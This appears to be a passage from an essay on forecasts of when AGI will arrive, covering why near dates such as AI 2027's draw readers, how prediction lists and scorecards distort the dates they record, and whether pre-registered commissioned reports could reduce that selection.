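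Two prominent forecasters don't fit the pattern. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists 24 median dates for AGI that Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland have held since 2018, some of them reconstructed from answers to other questions. None was 15 to 25 years ahead at the time. Kokotajlo's median went from 30 years ahead in early 2020 to about ten that November, and Lifland's went from 28 years ahead in July 2022 to 14 in January 2024. They don't seem to have been drawn to the 15-to-25-year range, but two people who changed their minds quickly can't tell us much about forecasters in general.

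*AI 2027* attracted readers with a date less than three years away. This is evidence against a fixed ideal distance of twenty years, but it fits Bostrom's reasoning rather well. In 2014, someone who predicted human-level AI within three years would have had little evidence to cite. By 2025, many readers had used AI that could write code and hold a conversation, so they could imagine the remaining steps happening soon. If Bostrom is right about why some distances attract readers, the ideal distance should shrink as the technology improves. If it stayed at twenty years for decades, that would be evidence against his explanation.

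### How *AI 2027* got its date and its readers

Kokotajlo's median for AGI had been 2027 for about a year when the group began the first draft of *AI 2027* in January 2024. It moved to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. The group considered moving the story back a year, but decided that this would take a lot of work and wouldn't change its implications. Lifland's median moved from 2038 when drafting began to 2031 at publication. The group disclosed in the website's first footnote that the authors' medians were somewhat later than 2027. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review by a reader who knew the project, found only one person associated with it who might have expected events to move as fast as the story.

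Lifland later said it would have been reasonable to push for a date between his and Kokotajlo's. He hadn't really considered it, because Kokotajlo was leading the project and 2027 seemed plausible enough. He gave some weight to warning people that things could change very soon, but said he had not explicitly considered how well the date would spread.

Joint forecasts could become too early even if no one wants attention, because people who expect AI soonest have the most urgent reason to lead a project that warns about it, and the leader's date may become the project's date. Suppose pairs of co-authors are drawn at random from a group whose dates have a standard deviation of 15 years, and each pair publishes the earlier of its two dates. The published dates would average about 8.5 years earlier than the group's mean. Co-authors usually agree more than random pairs do, so the real effect is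 probably smaller. At publication, Kokotajlo's median was only a year and a half earlier than the average of his and Lifland's.

Lifland told AXRP that the title "AI 2027" was one reason many people focused on the date, more than the team had anticipated. The team held a survey to choose the title, and Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", followed by "Crunchtime 2027" and "What Superintelligence Looks Like". Discussions had already convinced him that the title should be short and contain the number 27. In hindsight, he thought only his third choice would have been better. Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that the title sacrificed credibility in 2027 for short-term gains. One reader defended it, arguing that the alternatives would have attracted less attention. Another thought that calling the scenario "AI 2029" would not have saved it if AI progress had disappointed everyone by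 the end of 2027.

The scenario had other advantages. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the popular blogger Scott Alexander volunteered to rewrite it in an engaging style. Hundreds of people reviewed drafts, and a separate organisation designed the website. Titotal suspected that the scenario succeeded because it combined a gripping story with research that looked rigorous.

Within a few weeks, almost a million people had visited the AI 2027 website and 166,000 had watched an interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander, according to AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. These are the group's own figures, and visitors did not necessarily read the long scenario. Lifland put the response at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected. The scenario was also covered abroad. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* analyses nine items, including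 mainstream reports, online videos and personal blogs.

A video-maker who covered the *AI 2027* scenario drew 8.1 times her average audience. Because the presenter is the same, this comparison gets closer to measuring the appeal of the subject itself. But the figure comes from people who had made their own successful video about *AI 2027* and were listing examples of its popularity, so they were less likely to include videos that did badly.

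The readers also arrived before the corrections. One version of the model behind the date assumed that the length of coding task AI can complete would double in 4.5 months, and that each later doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

As titotal pointed out, the task length therefore becomes infinite in less than four years whatever its starting value, even a tiny fraction of a second. The forecasters had given this kind of curve a little under half the weight. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and agreed to fix several, but still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. By July 2025, partly because of corrections to the model, Lifland's median for AGI had moved from 2031 to 2033, a change that anyone who visited only in April would have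 missed.

Newspapers presented the date as even more certain. After the group published a new model in December 2025, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027". The AI Futures Project objected to similar articles in several newspapers because they compared the old scenario's most likely year with a new median. Some of the articles also attributed Lifland's numbers to Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035.

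These articles show that a move towards later dates can also make headlines, although the fame of the original date probably helped. Lifland and colleagues reported in August 2026 that the group's dates had since moved slightly earlier. Comparing the coverage of the two revisions would be a small test of whether newspapers prefer to report revisions in one direction.

### Comparing it with other widely read texts

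*Situational Awareness* (2024), a long series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, also argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible, but mainly by extending trends. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Even God Can't Skip the Bureaucrats* (2025) judged the essays similar to *AI 2027* in quality, depth and angle, and saw the extreme concreteness of *AI 2027* as the main difference. It considered concrete claims easier to test afterwards but harder to get right.

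*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, came out in the same month as *AI 2027*. It compares AI with electricity and the internet and predicts that AI's largest effects will take decades, because people and organisations need time to adapt. It doesn't name a year when everything changes, so journalists have no date to put in a headline.

| Text | Published | What it expects | Form | Public audience count |
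|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | 2024 | AGI plausible by 2027 | Essays based on trends | None known |
| *AI 2027* | 2025 | Superhuman AI in 2027, in the story | Month-by-month scenario | Almost a million visitors in the first weeks |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | 2025 | Large effects over decades | Essay | None known |
| *Broad Timelines* | 2026 | Median of 2038, with a very wide range | Essay | None known |

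The other three seem to have no public audience figures comparable to those for *AI 2027*. The common impression that early forecasts get far more readers may be right, but it rests on how often people mention them and on one audience count from a publisher that was pleased with it.

Better figures for these four texts wouldn't isolate the effect of the date. The texts also differ in form, length, authorship and publicity, and people remember them because they did well. A near date and a good story don't guarantee success. The AI Futures Project offered $2,500 for high-quality alternative scenarios and named three existing ones that met its standard, including *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, but these seem much less widely known. *Situational Awareness* suggests that a text with a near date doesn't need a story to be widely read. The AI Futures Project's newer scenario, *AI 2040*, might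 be a better comparison, since it involves some of the same people and has a later year in its title. But it describes a plan for making AI go well, so its subject could explain any difference in readership.

### Negative headlines and famous experts

Experiments can separate the effect of a headline from that of the article. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Claire Robertson and colleagues, 2023) analysed tests in which the website Upworthy randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story. The tests included about 105,000 headlines, which were seen 370 million times and clicked on 5.7 million times. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%.

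That increase is relative, and people clicked on only about 1.5% of the headlines they saw, so an extra negative word produced roughly one more click for every 2,800 times a headline appeared. In the example with 100 forecasters, a forecast of 2030 had 20 times as many readers as a forecast of 2090. A headline would need about 130 extra negative words to produce that ratio through wording alone. If early forecasts have many times as many readers as late ones, most of the difference must come from something else, such as famous authors, recommendations from friends or the story itself.

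The result also concerns negative words in general, not near dates. "AI bubble will burst" is a negative headline for a late forecast, and "AI will cure cancer by 2030" is a positive one for an early forecast. Words that expressed fear slightly lowered the click rate, while words that expressed sadness raised it. So the experiments don't support the idea that early forecasts attract clicks because they are frightening. A website could test whether near dates attract readers by publishing one scenario under several titles, with the year in the title assigned at random, and counting how many visitors click on each version and finish it.

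For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected forecasts of political and economic events from 284 experts over about two decades and compared them with what happened. Experts in demand with the media tended to be more overconfident and less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues. A likely explanation is that audiences and producers prefer someone with one big idea and few doubts.

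For AI, this is a reason to distrust confident forecasts rather than early ones. Someone who insists that AGI is impossible this century makes as good a media guest as someone who insists it will arrive next year. Tetlock's finding was also a correlation, and fame may have made some of his experts overconfident. He could check his experts' answers within years, but nobody can yet check the main AI timeline forecasts. Where people have checked short-range forecasts of AI progress, famous forecasters haven't been obviously less accurate. In Todd's comparison, the heads of AI companies had been less wrong than superforecasters or the public.

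*AI 2027* doesn't fit Tetlock's pattern neatly either. Kokotajlo is well known for predicting AI soon, but in early 2026 his 80% range for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord thought a policymaker who had this range explained to them would conclude that Kokotajlo had no idea when such AI would arrive. Much of the overconfidence that people saw in *AI 2027* came from its title, newspaper reports and readers who never saw the footnote, rather than from the forecasts behind it.

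### How much extra attention early dates deserve

In 2025, members of the same forum disagreed about whether the attention to early dates was a problem. One agreed that coverage was biased towards very short timelines, but thought this made sense because people need to act now if AI is coming soon, and have time to act later if it is coming late. Another replied that this might be a good reason to pay more attention to early dates, but that such predictions spread because they are surprising. It would be a coincidence, this member argued, if surprise produced the right amount of extra attention, or even the right order of magnitude. They wanted people to discount the effect of popularity completely first, and then decide how much extra weight early dates deserve.

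The reply seems right, and it's possible to put rough numbers on it. The attention a period deserves should be proportional to the chance that AI arrives then, multiplied by how much good a given amount of attention would do if it did. Ord divides Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast by US presidential term. He gets a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. If attention does three times as much good for the current term as for any later period, the current term deserves

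(28 × 3) ÷ (28 × 3 + 72) = 54%

of it. In the invented example, 86% of readings were of the earliest date. To justify that much attention to the current term, attention to it would have to do about 16 times as much good.

Nobody knows the real multiplier, and people disagree over whether it even favours the earliest dates. One person who replied to Ord argued that it does, because the next few years will resemble today and so are easier to plan for, and because AI that arrives early is more dangerous, as people will have had less time to prepare. This person also thought that work aimed at short timelines would be more useful if AI came late than work aimed at long timelines would be if it came early. Ord had already suggested that people who work on AI risk are hedging heavily against early arrival and may even be betting on it. He would like governments and universities to do more of this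 kind of hedging.

The forum member who had defended the attention to early dates became less sure when questioned further. They thought it would be very hard to do anything if AI arrived in under five years, and that there was much more hope if it took five to 15. If so, the most useful forecasts to read might be those for the 2030s. They also expected many people to think forecasters had confidently predicted a very early date, which would cause conflict later. By the end, both sides wanted more coverage of longer timelines, and the forum member offered to help make something like *AI 2027* but set later.

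The effect of drawing more attention to an early date also depends on who is reading. Sarma and colleagues recommend that government planners prepare for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and underprepared for, even if they are unlikely, as military planners already do for a war over Taiwan. An early AI scenario fits that description, and planners are used to working on things that probably won't happen, while members of the public aren't. Another participant in the forum discussion thought that most people treat a 10% chance of disaster either as something that won't happen or as something that will. For them, more attention to an early date may only change which of these they wrongly believe.

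Readers can overcorrect for these effects. In 2021, Lifland's median for transformative AI was about 2060, and he generally applied the rule that people interested in AI and AI safety are biased towards short timelines or selected for them. In 2022, he concluded that he had badly underestimated progress on two important benchmarks. The AI Futures Project records that by April 2025 his median for AGI was 2031, only three years later than Kokotajlo's.

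## How lists of predictions and track records lose the later dates

Many readers find forecasts in compiled lists or in reviews of past forecasters' accuracy. Both can favour some dates even if the original forecasts don't. A compiler might record "AI by 2040" but ignore "no AI by 2040", and a reviewer can check some outcomes years before others.

### How the year in a question becomes a forecast

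In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The official record of the wager, Kapor and Kurzweil's *Bet 1* (2002), lists Kapor as the predictor because they bet on his claim that no computer would pass by then. Yet AI Impacts found that the MIRI collection of public predictions had counted only Kurzweil's side of the bet, which expected AI sooner, and ignored Kapor's.

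The collection also contained several predictions that AI was 70 years away. They came from a group of people who were apparently asked to choose between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". The compilers entered each answer of "within 70 years" as a prediction of 70 years and left out everyone else. If the question had said 40 years, the list would have contained predictions of 40 years instead, even if nobody's beliefs had been different.

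The table shows how this method affects a group whose median dates follow a normal distribution with a mean of 2050 and a standard deviation of 15 years.

| Year in the question | Share who expect AI by then | Date the list records | True median of those recorded | True median of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 25% | 2040 | 2033 | 2050 |
| 2050 | 50% | 2050 | 2040 | 2050 |
| 2070 | 91% | 2070 | 2048 | 2050 |

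When a list turns yes-or-no answers about whether AI will exist by a given year into predicted dates, leaving out the people who said no removes the late dates. Recording that year as the prediction of everyone who said yes makes their dates too late, because someone who expects AI in 2035 will also agree that it will exist by 2070. The list is therefore too early if the question asks about a near year and too late if it asks about a distant one.

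Under AI Impacts' rule for avoiding this, anyone who records opinions that AI will arrive before a date must also record opinions that it will arrive after that date. Its version of the collection, described in *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, has two fields for each person: the latest year by which they have implied that AI is still unlikely, and the earliest year by which they have implied that it is likely. Kapor's 2029 goes in the first field, Kurzweil's 2029 goes in the second, and a forecast of "about 2045" fills both.

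A recorded year may be far from what the person believes. When a whole group has answered the same question, it is better to record the share who said yes. In the table, 25% expect AI by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 91% by 2070, so the group's median is 2050, even though nobody named a date.

These errors may not have mattered much in the MIRI collection. After AI Impacts cleaned it, the median date was still 2030 by Armstrong and Sotala's way of reading the statements, and the mean moved from 2040 to 2046. AI Impacts also removed duplicates and off-topic entries, so the change in the mean wasn't all due to reverse predictions.

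### What current collections include

Jessica Taylor, who argued that financial incentives make published timelines too short, collects AI predictions every year. Her *2025 in AI predictions* lists 73 predictions made in 2025 about later years, under headings from 2026 to 2050. She calls it a convenience sample and says she prefers specific, near-term predictions because she can evaluate them sooner. She also includes sceptics, and about ten of the 73 predictions are that something will not happen.

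Readers could easily misunderstand the headings, though. Taylor lists Bindu Reddy, who runs an AI company, under 2026 for saying that true AGI was "at least 18 months away", and the AI researcher Andrew Ng under 2045 for saying it was "decades away or longer". Both headings are close to the earliest date that the statement allows. But when people gave a range, she used the latest date. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, is also under 2045, for saying that AI would take five to 20 years to learn as well as a human.

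The headings work well as a timetable for checking predictions. A reader who mistook them for forecast dates would conclude that Ng and Sutskever agree, and that the median prediction is for 2029. Many of the entries are about subjects other than AGI, such as data centres, robots and films.

Dashboards turn such material into a chart. Dilmegani's *AGI/Singularity*, which the commercial site AIMultiple updated in November 2026, advertises an analysis of 10,000 predictions. That number combines over 6,000 survey participants, 3,900 predictions from forecasting platforms and 18 individual experts. Some of the participants made no prediction. Dilmegani reports that 550 people answered Müller and Bostrom's survey, but Müller and Bostrom invited about that many and only 170 answered.

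The dashboard gives a date for AGI between the late 2020s and early 2030s at the top, but further down it reports medians between 2047 and 2061 for most of the surveys. The headline date is much closer to the views of the entrepreneurs and the forecasting platforms than to those of the survey participants, who make up most of the 10,000 people counted.

In one of the surveys, from 2019, 45% of respondents expected AGI before 2060, 34% expected it after 2060 and 21% thought it would never happen. The median is after 2060 if the compiler counts everyone, but before 2060 if the compiler drops the people who said never, because 57% of the rest expected AGI before then. Dilmegani reports the 21%, but the chart plots weighted averages, which cannot include "never".

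The dashboard also lists dates from 14 prominent entrepreneurs and researchers. Their median is about 2029, using the midpoint of any range. Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers who think that scaling up language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, appear elsewhere on the dashboard but not in this list. Adding both with late dates would move the median by only about half a year. Seven such additions would move it to 2040, and there are many candidates. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey didn't collect dates, so it adds nothing to the chart. Some of those respondents may still expect AGI soon by another route.

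Compilers can also make dates later by mistake. Dilmegani gives Kurzweil's date as 2045, but that is when Kurzweil expects the singularity, a period of runaway technological change. He expects human-level AI in 2029, the same year as in his bet with Kapor.

Lists that count statements instead of people have a further bias towards early dates, because a near date soon expires and needs replacing. Someone who always expects AGI next year can make ten predictions in ten years, while someone who expects it in 2060 can make just one. The AGI list in Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026), from an anonymous website, has three entries for Elon Musk, two of them for 2025. AI Impacts dealt with this by removing a person's repeated predictions within ten years. Ten years now seems too long, since Kokotajlo's median moved by about two decades in 2020 alone. Keeping only each person's latest forecast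 would remove both repeated predictions and abandoned views.

### Pessimists who never make a prediction

Better recording cannot recover predictions that nobody made. The futurist Anders Sandberg raised this problem after a review found that public predictions about cultured meat had mostly been too optimistic. He suspected a "publication bias" in predictions about technology. Pessimists may not respond when asked about a technology because they think it is impossible or irrelevant. Others may expect it to take so long, and be so unsure how long, that they don't want to name a date.

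Sandberg only suspected this and had no count of the pessimists who stayed silent. But if he is right, a field can look more foolish in hindsight than it was, because the people who would have been right never made a prediction.

The omission of later dates may partly explain AI's reputation for failed predictions. Dilmegani warns that AI researchers have been too optimistic before, and cites Herbert Simon's 1965 claim that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. People remember Simon's claim because it failed so clearly. The researchers who answered Michie's 1973 survey were much more cautious, but few people cite them.

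### Why early arrivals count first

Track records can also mislead when they are complete and the forecasts are honest. An evaluator can score every forecast of an election at once because its date is known, but a technological milestone has no fixed date. A prediction that it will happen by 2030 can come true at any time before then, but can't fail until 2030. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) shows that this makes accurate forecasters seem to have underestimated how often events happen.

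Suppose that at the start of 2021 a forecaster gives each of 200 unrelated events a 30% chance of happening by a deadline, and that 30% is exactly right. Half of the events have a deadline at the end of 2025 and half at the end of 2030. Those that happen are equally likely to do so at any time before the deadline. At the end of 2025, an evaluator collects every question that has an answer:

- Of the 100 events with a 2025 deadline, 30 have happened and 70 have not.
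- Of the 100 events with a 2030 deadline, 15 have already happened. The other 85 are still undecided, so the evaluator leaves them out.

The evaluator sees that 45 of 115 events (39%) happened and concludes that the forecaster was too cautious. By the end of 2030, 60 of 200 events have happened, or exactly 30%.

The bias can also make a less accurate forecaster look better. Suppose a rival gave every event a 40% chance. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. In 2025, the rival appears to be better, scoring 0.238 to the accurate forecaster's 0.247. In 2030, the accurate forecaster is ahead, scoring 0.21 to the rival's 0.22.

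Lehmann ran a larger version of this test by simulating 100,000 events with random timing and random deadlines. Each simulated forecast equaled the event's exact probability. When Lehmann checked the forecasts at ten points in time, they looked too low at every point except the last, when all the deadlines had passed.

To test whether the bias matters in practice, Lehmann collected 435,259 Metaculus forecasts, made by 12,795 people about 2,018 events that had an outcome by August 2024. Only 35 of the events had a deadline after that month. For example, one question asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. They did so in 2021, but if they hadn't, the question would still have been open when Lehmann collected the data. Including those 35 events raised the apparent frequency of the forecast events, relative to the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage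 points. An increase was certain because all 35 had happened, but its size shows that even 1.7% of the events can have a measurable effect.

In the example with 200 events, half have distant deadlines and the distortion is nine percentage points. It could be much larger for AI timelines, because a larger share of the questions have distant deadlines.

Lehmann's remedy is to leave out every question whose deadline has not passed, even if the answer is already known. This discards some data, but whether a question counts no longer depends on what happened. Metaculus already adjusts its public track record for this bias. A better solution is to ask forecasters for a probability for each year, so that an evaluator can compare the forecasts with events up to the present. Kokotajlo's August forecast for the Automated Coder partly allows this. He gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by January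 2027, and an evaluator can score that forecast then whether or not it has arrived.

Lehmann and Yannick Hoga argue that impatient forecasters have a reason to report earlier dates than they believe, because when an event happens early, the people who gave it a high probability get their good scores early. Removing questions from the data afterwards would not correct this bias in the forecasts themselves.

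### The AI record in 2026

Scorecards of AGI predictions currently make people who gave early dates look worse than people who gave later ones. Until AGI arrives, an evaluator can mark a prediction of "AGI by" some year as wrong once that year has passed, but can't mark any as correct. Inhumain lists 16 predictions about AGI and marks three as wrong, one as partially correct and 12 as pending. The three marked wrong all had a 2025 deadline. Inhumain concludes that people who predict rapid AGI timelines "have consistently been wrong".

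The three verdicts are fair because the deadlines had passed. But any scorecard would show the same pattern as long as AGI had not arrived, so the pattern is little evidence about a forecast for 2028. If AGI arrived next year, several pending predictions would become correct at once. Under its rules, Inhumain also generally does not penalise people who wrongly predicted that something would not happen, which further favours the sceptics.

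Kurzweil could win his bet with Kapor as soon as a computer passes the Turing test, while Kapor has to wait until the end of 2029. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) have put Kurzweil's chance of winning at 85%. *On January 1 2030 there will be no AGI* is in the same position as Kapor, because it can be proved wrong before that date but can't be proved right until then.

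The evidence that experts underestimated AI is stronger where it comes from benchmark scores. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines forecasts that 169 people made in 2022, using 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the scores AI actually reached:

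| Benchmark | What it tests | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |

A benchmark has a best score on any given date, whether progress has been fast or slow, so comparing that score with a forecast for the same date reveals overestimates as easily as underestimates. However, the three results are closer to one surprise than three, because the same improvements in AI raise all three scores. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a one in 740 chance of all three occurring.

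The tournament's most striking result is more exposed to the bias. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave 2.3% to 40 different milestones would expect about one of them to happen. To judge the forecasters fairly, an evaluator would have to include the milestones they thought equally unlikely by 2025 that did not happen. The rule "resolved by mid-2025" is also looser than Lehmann's, because it could admit a question with a later deadline if the event happened early.

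The institute's later finding that its expert panel had underestimated progress on a programming benchmark has a similar weakness. If the panel had overestimated progress on another benchmark, nobody could have confirmed it until the end of 2026, because the best score could still have risen before then.

*AI 2027* contains many predictions about 2025, which its authors graded in early 2026. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on the quantitative measures at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, events that take two and a half years in the scenario would take almost four. Because 2025 was over, the grading could count slow results as well as fast ones.

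Part of the shortfall comes from a change in the authors' estimates rather than slow progress. A commenter on the blog Second Thoughts, writing as one of the graders, said the figure for how much AI speeds up research was only 17% because the graders had compared their best guess for February 2026 with an April 2025 estimate they no longer believed. The commenter also said that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario.

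Other records of short-range forecasts also have fixed dates. The survey that Epoch AI analysed asked people to forecast AI progress over 2025. State of AI Report, an annual review, makes roughly ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades them in the following edition. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. The record is complete and has a regular scoring date, but the totals don't show whether the wrong predictions were overestimates or underestimates.

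Taylor also evaluated 12 predictions about 2025. She judged ten wrong, nine of them because they expected too much of AI. The year had ended, so timing can't explain this result. But she chose the predictions herself, and she points out that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive progress.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades Aschenbrenner's essays before their main date, 2027. It rates three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade.

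| Record | When the forecasts were due | Result | Open to the surprisingly-early bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, benchmarks | By mid-2025 | Too little progress expected | Probably not |
| Forecasting Research Institute, Olympiad gold | No natural date | Too little progress expected | Yes, if chosen because it happened |
| AI Futures Project | 2025 | Too much progress expected | No |
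| State of AI Report | Within 12 months | 48% fully correct | No |
| Taylor | 2025 | Too much progress expected | No, but she chose the predictions |
| *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* | Mostly 2027 | Three on track, one wrong | Yes |

The benchmark forecasts from 2022 were too low, and those in *AI 2027* and most of those on Taylor's list were too high, but these results don't conflict. Different people made the forecasts, and the ones for 2025 came after two years in which AI had repeatedly surprised experts. Progress could easily have been faster than superforecasters expected in 2022 and slower than *AI 2027* predicted in 2025.

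## Reports commissioned before their conclusions are known

A funder could avoid much of this selection by commissioning reports on AI timelines before anyone knows what dates they will give, and then publishing them all. The idea comes from science, where researchers can register a study before they have results, and some journals will agree in advance to publish it. But a timeline report differs from an experiment in that its author usually has a date in mind already.

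### What the funder would promise

The funder would have to make five promises, each of which protects the forecast at a different step.

| Promise | What it protects | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose authors without regard to their dates | Who gets asked | The funder hires people whose dates it already likes |
| Fix the question in advance | What the date refers to | The author picks the milestone that gives the most striking date |
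| Set a deadline | Whether the report gets finished | An unwelcome report stays in draft |
| Pay the same whatever the answer | What the author writes | The author leans towards the date that will earn more work |
| Publish every report | What readers can see | The funder releases only the reports it agrees with |

The promises depend on one another. Publishing every report achieves little if the funder has hired ten people who all expect AI by 2030. The deadline matters too, because a report can go unpublished without anyone suppressing it. Cotra, who wrote *Biological Anchors* for Open Philanthropy, has said that all of the organization's timeline reports grew much larger than planned, partly because it was hard to tell when they were finished.

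No funder appears to have made all five promises for AI timelines, or published a detailed plan to do so. Standing expert panels fix their questions and publish the results, but they collect short answers rather than reports. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* mentions another partial case. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Hypermind, a company that runs forecasting contests. The forecasters greatly underestimated that progress, and nobody could leave the result out because the questions and answers were on record beforehand.

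### What pre-registration changed in science

Researchers pre-register a study by publicly recording their hypothesis and planned analysis before they collect the data. In a registered report, the journal also reviews the plan and agrees to publish the paper whatever the result.

Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared registered reports with ordinary psychology papers in *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021). They found support for the first hypothesis in 96% of 152 ordinary papers, but in only 44% of 71 registered reports.

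If selective publication explained the whole gap, positive results would have to be about 30 times as likely to appear as negative ones:

(96 ÷ 4) ÷ (44 ÷ 56) ≈ 30.

That is close to what Andrews and Kasy estimated for experimental economics and psychology by other methods. But selective publication probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In ordinary papers, researchers can also try several analyses until one gives a positive result. More than half of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, and researchers often repeat a study because they doubt its finding. Among the registered reports that tested something new, about half had positive results, so the gap remains large.

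Medicine shows a similar change. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), looked at large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published after 2000, when researchers had to register their trials. Standard care had also improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

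Registration works poorly if nobody checks it. For *COMPare* (2019), Ben Goldacre and colleagues compared 67 trials in leading medical journals with their registered plans. In 58 of them, the researchers had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. If timeline reports were registered, someone would need to check them against their plans too.

### Why a forecast is not an experiment

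A forecaster can often work out what date a model will produce before agreeing to use it, whereas a psychologist who registers a study can't know the result because the participants haven't done anything yet.

*Biological Anchors* shows how much freedom an author has even with a fixed method. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with the techniques of 2020, reduced that amount to allow for better techniques, and asked when somebody could afford the training run. Her six hypotheses about the 2020 amount had medians from about 10²⁸ to about 10⁴¹ calculations.

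Suppose the computing power that someone can afford doubles every two and a half years, while the amount needed halves every three. Each extra factor of ten in the amount needed then delays the date by

log₂10 ÷ (1/2.5 + 1/3) ≈ 4.5 years.

Two of Cotra's hypotheses have medians of 10³¹ and 3 × 10³⁴. At these rates, an author who used the larger number would forecast a date almost 16 years later than one who used the smaller.

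Kokotajlo changed the inputs he disagreed with in Cotra's spreadsheet at the time, and recalls getting a median of about 2030 instead of 2050. Yudkowsky asked why people didn't admit that they start with an intuition and then look for inputs to match it, if the same method could give either date. Kokotajlo answered that using the model had changed his intuitions, but he accepted that people tend to fit models to their intuitions and said his own still played a central part.

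Registering the method does little to constrain the forecast date unless the author also registers the inputs, and by the time the author can do that, most of the work is done. The author will always know their own starting view, but the funder can avoid choosing an author because of it. The author can also record a forecast date before starting, so that readers can see how much the research changed it.

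Some people might not want to reveal their starting date. One participant in the discussion wished that people would publish "hashes" of beliefs they couldn't share. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. Readers can't work backwards from the code to the text, but once they see the text, they can check that it produces the same code. The forecaster would have to add random characters to the text, because otherwise anyone could try every plausible year until one matched. A hash shows that nobody altered the forecast, but it doesn't prevent selection, because someone could publish hashes of ten dates and reveal only the one that came true. A register would therefore have to list every hash and require its owner to reveal the text on a fixed day.

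In a private exercise in 2017, Ord asked well-known staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, to draw their probabilities for AGI without seeing one another's curves. In a reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he listed the eight median dates: 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle of these is 2034, which Ord thinks has held up well. But he listed them in December 2025 to answer a criticism, and he might not have done so if they had aged badly. If he had promised in 2017 to publish them on a set date, readers would not have to wonder whether the results affected his decision to share them.

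### Open Philanthropy's three reports

The closest large example is a series of reports by Open Philanthropy's own staff, including Cotra. Tom Davidson wrote the other two reports in the table, *Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021) and *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023).

| Report | First public | Approach | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Biological Anchors* | September 2020, as a draft | Compares affordable computing power with estimates based largely on biology | Median of about 2050 |
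| *Semi-informative Priors* | March 2021 | Treats AGI like other ambitious research goals and sets aside most evidence about current AI | 8% by 2036, 20% by 2100 |
| Compute-centric report | January 2023 | Allows for AI speeding up AI research before it becomes transformative | Significantly earlier than *Biological Anchors* |

As in the proposed scheme, the funder of the series paid for long reports and published ones that gave very different dates. But its own staff wrote them, and the reports did not all forecast the same event. The funder also did not publish a list of planned reports in advance, so outsiders can't tell whether it abandoned any.

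Open Philanthropy also did not present the reports as settled policy. When Cotra posted her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she asked people not to share its main graphs on social media, because the conclusions were not yet Open Philanthropy's "institutional view" and many of the inputs were still changing. She later said Open Philanthropy was working on projects that might convince it of significantly shorter timelines. In August 2022 she moved her own median forecast from 2050 to 2040.

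### Yudkowsky's charge

In December 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that Open Philanthropy had held bad timelines, had let them determine its funding, and had promoted them at the expense of better ones. He said its staff had told him in person that *Biological Anchors* represented the kind of worldview that would determine whether his own organisation, MIRI, got money. He asked for evidence that, before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, people who forecast earlier dates had controlled substantial funding or had the funder's public backing, and he would not count evidence that the funder had merely tolerated their opinions.

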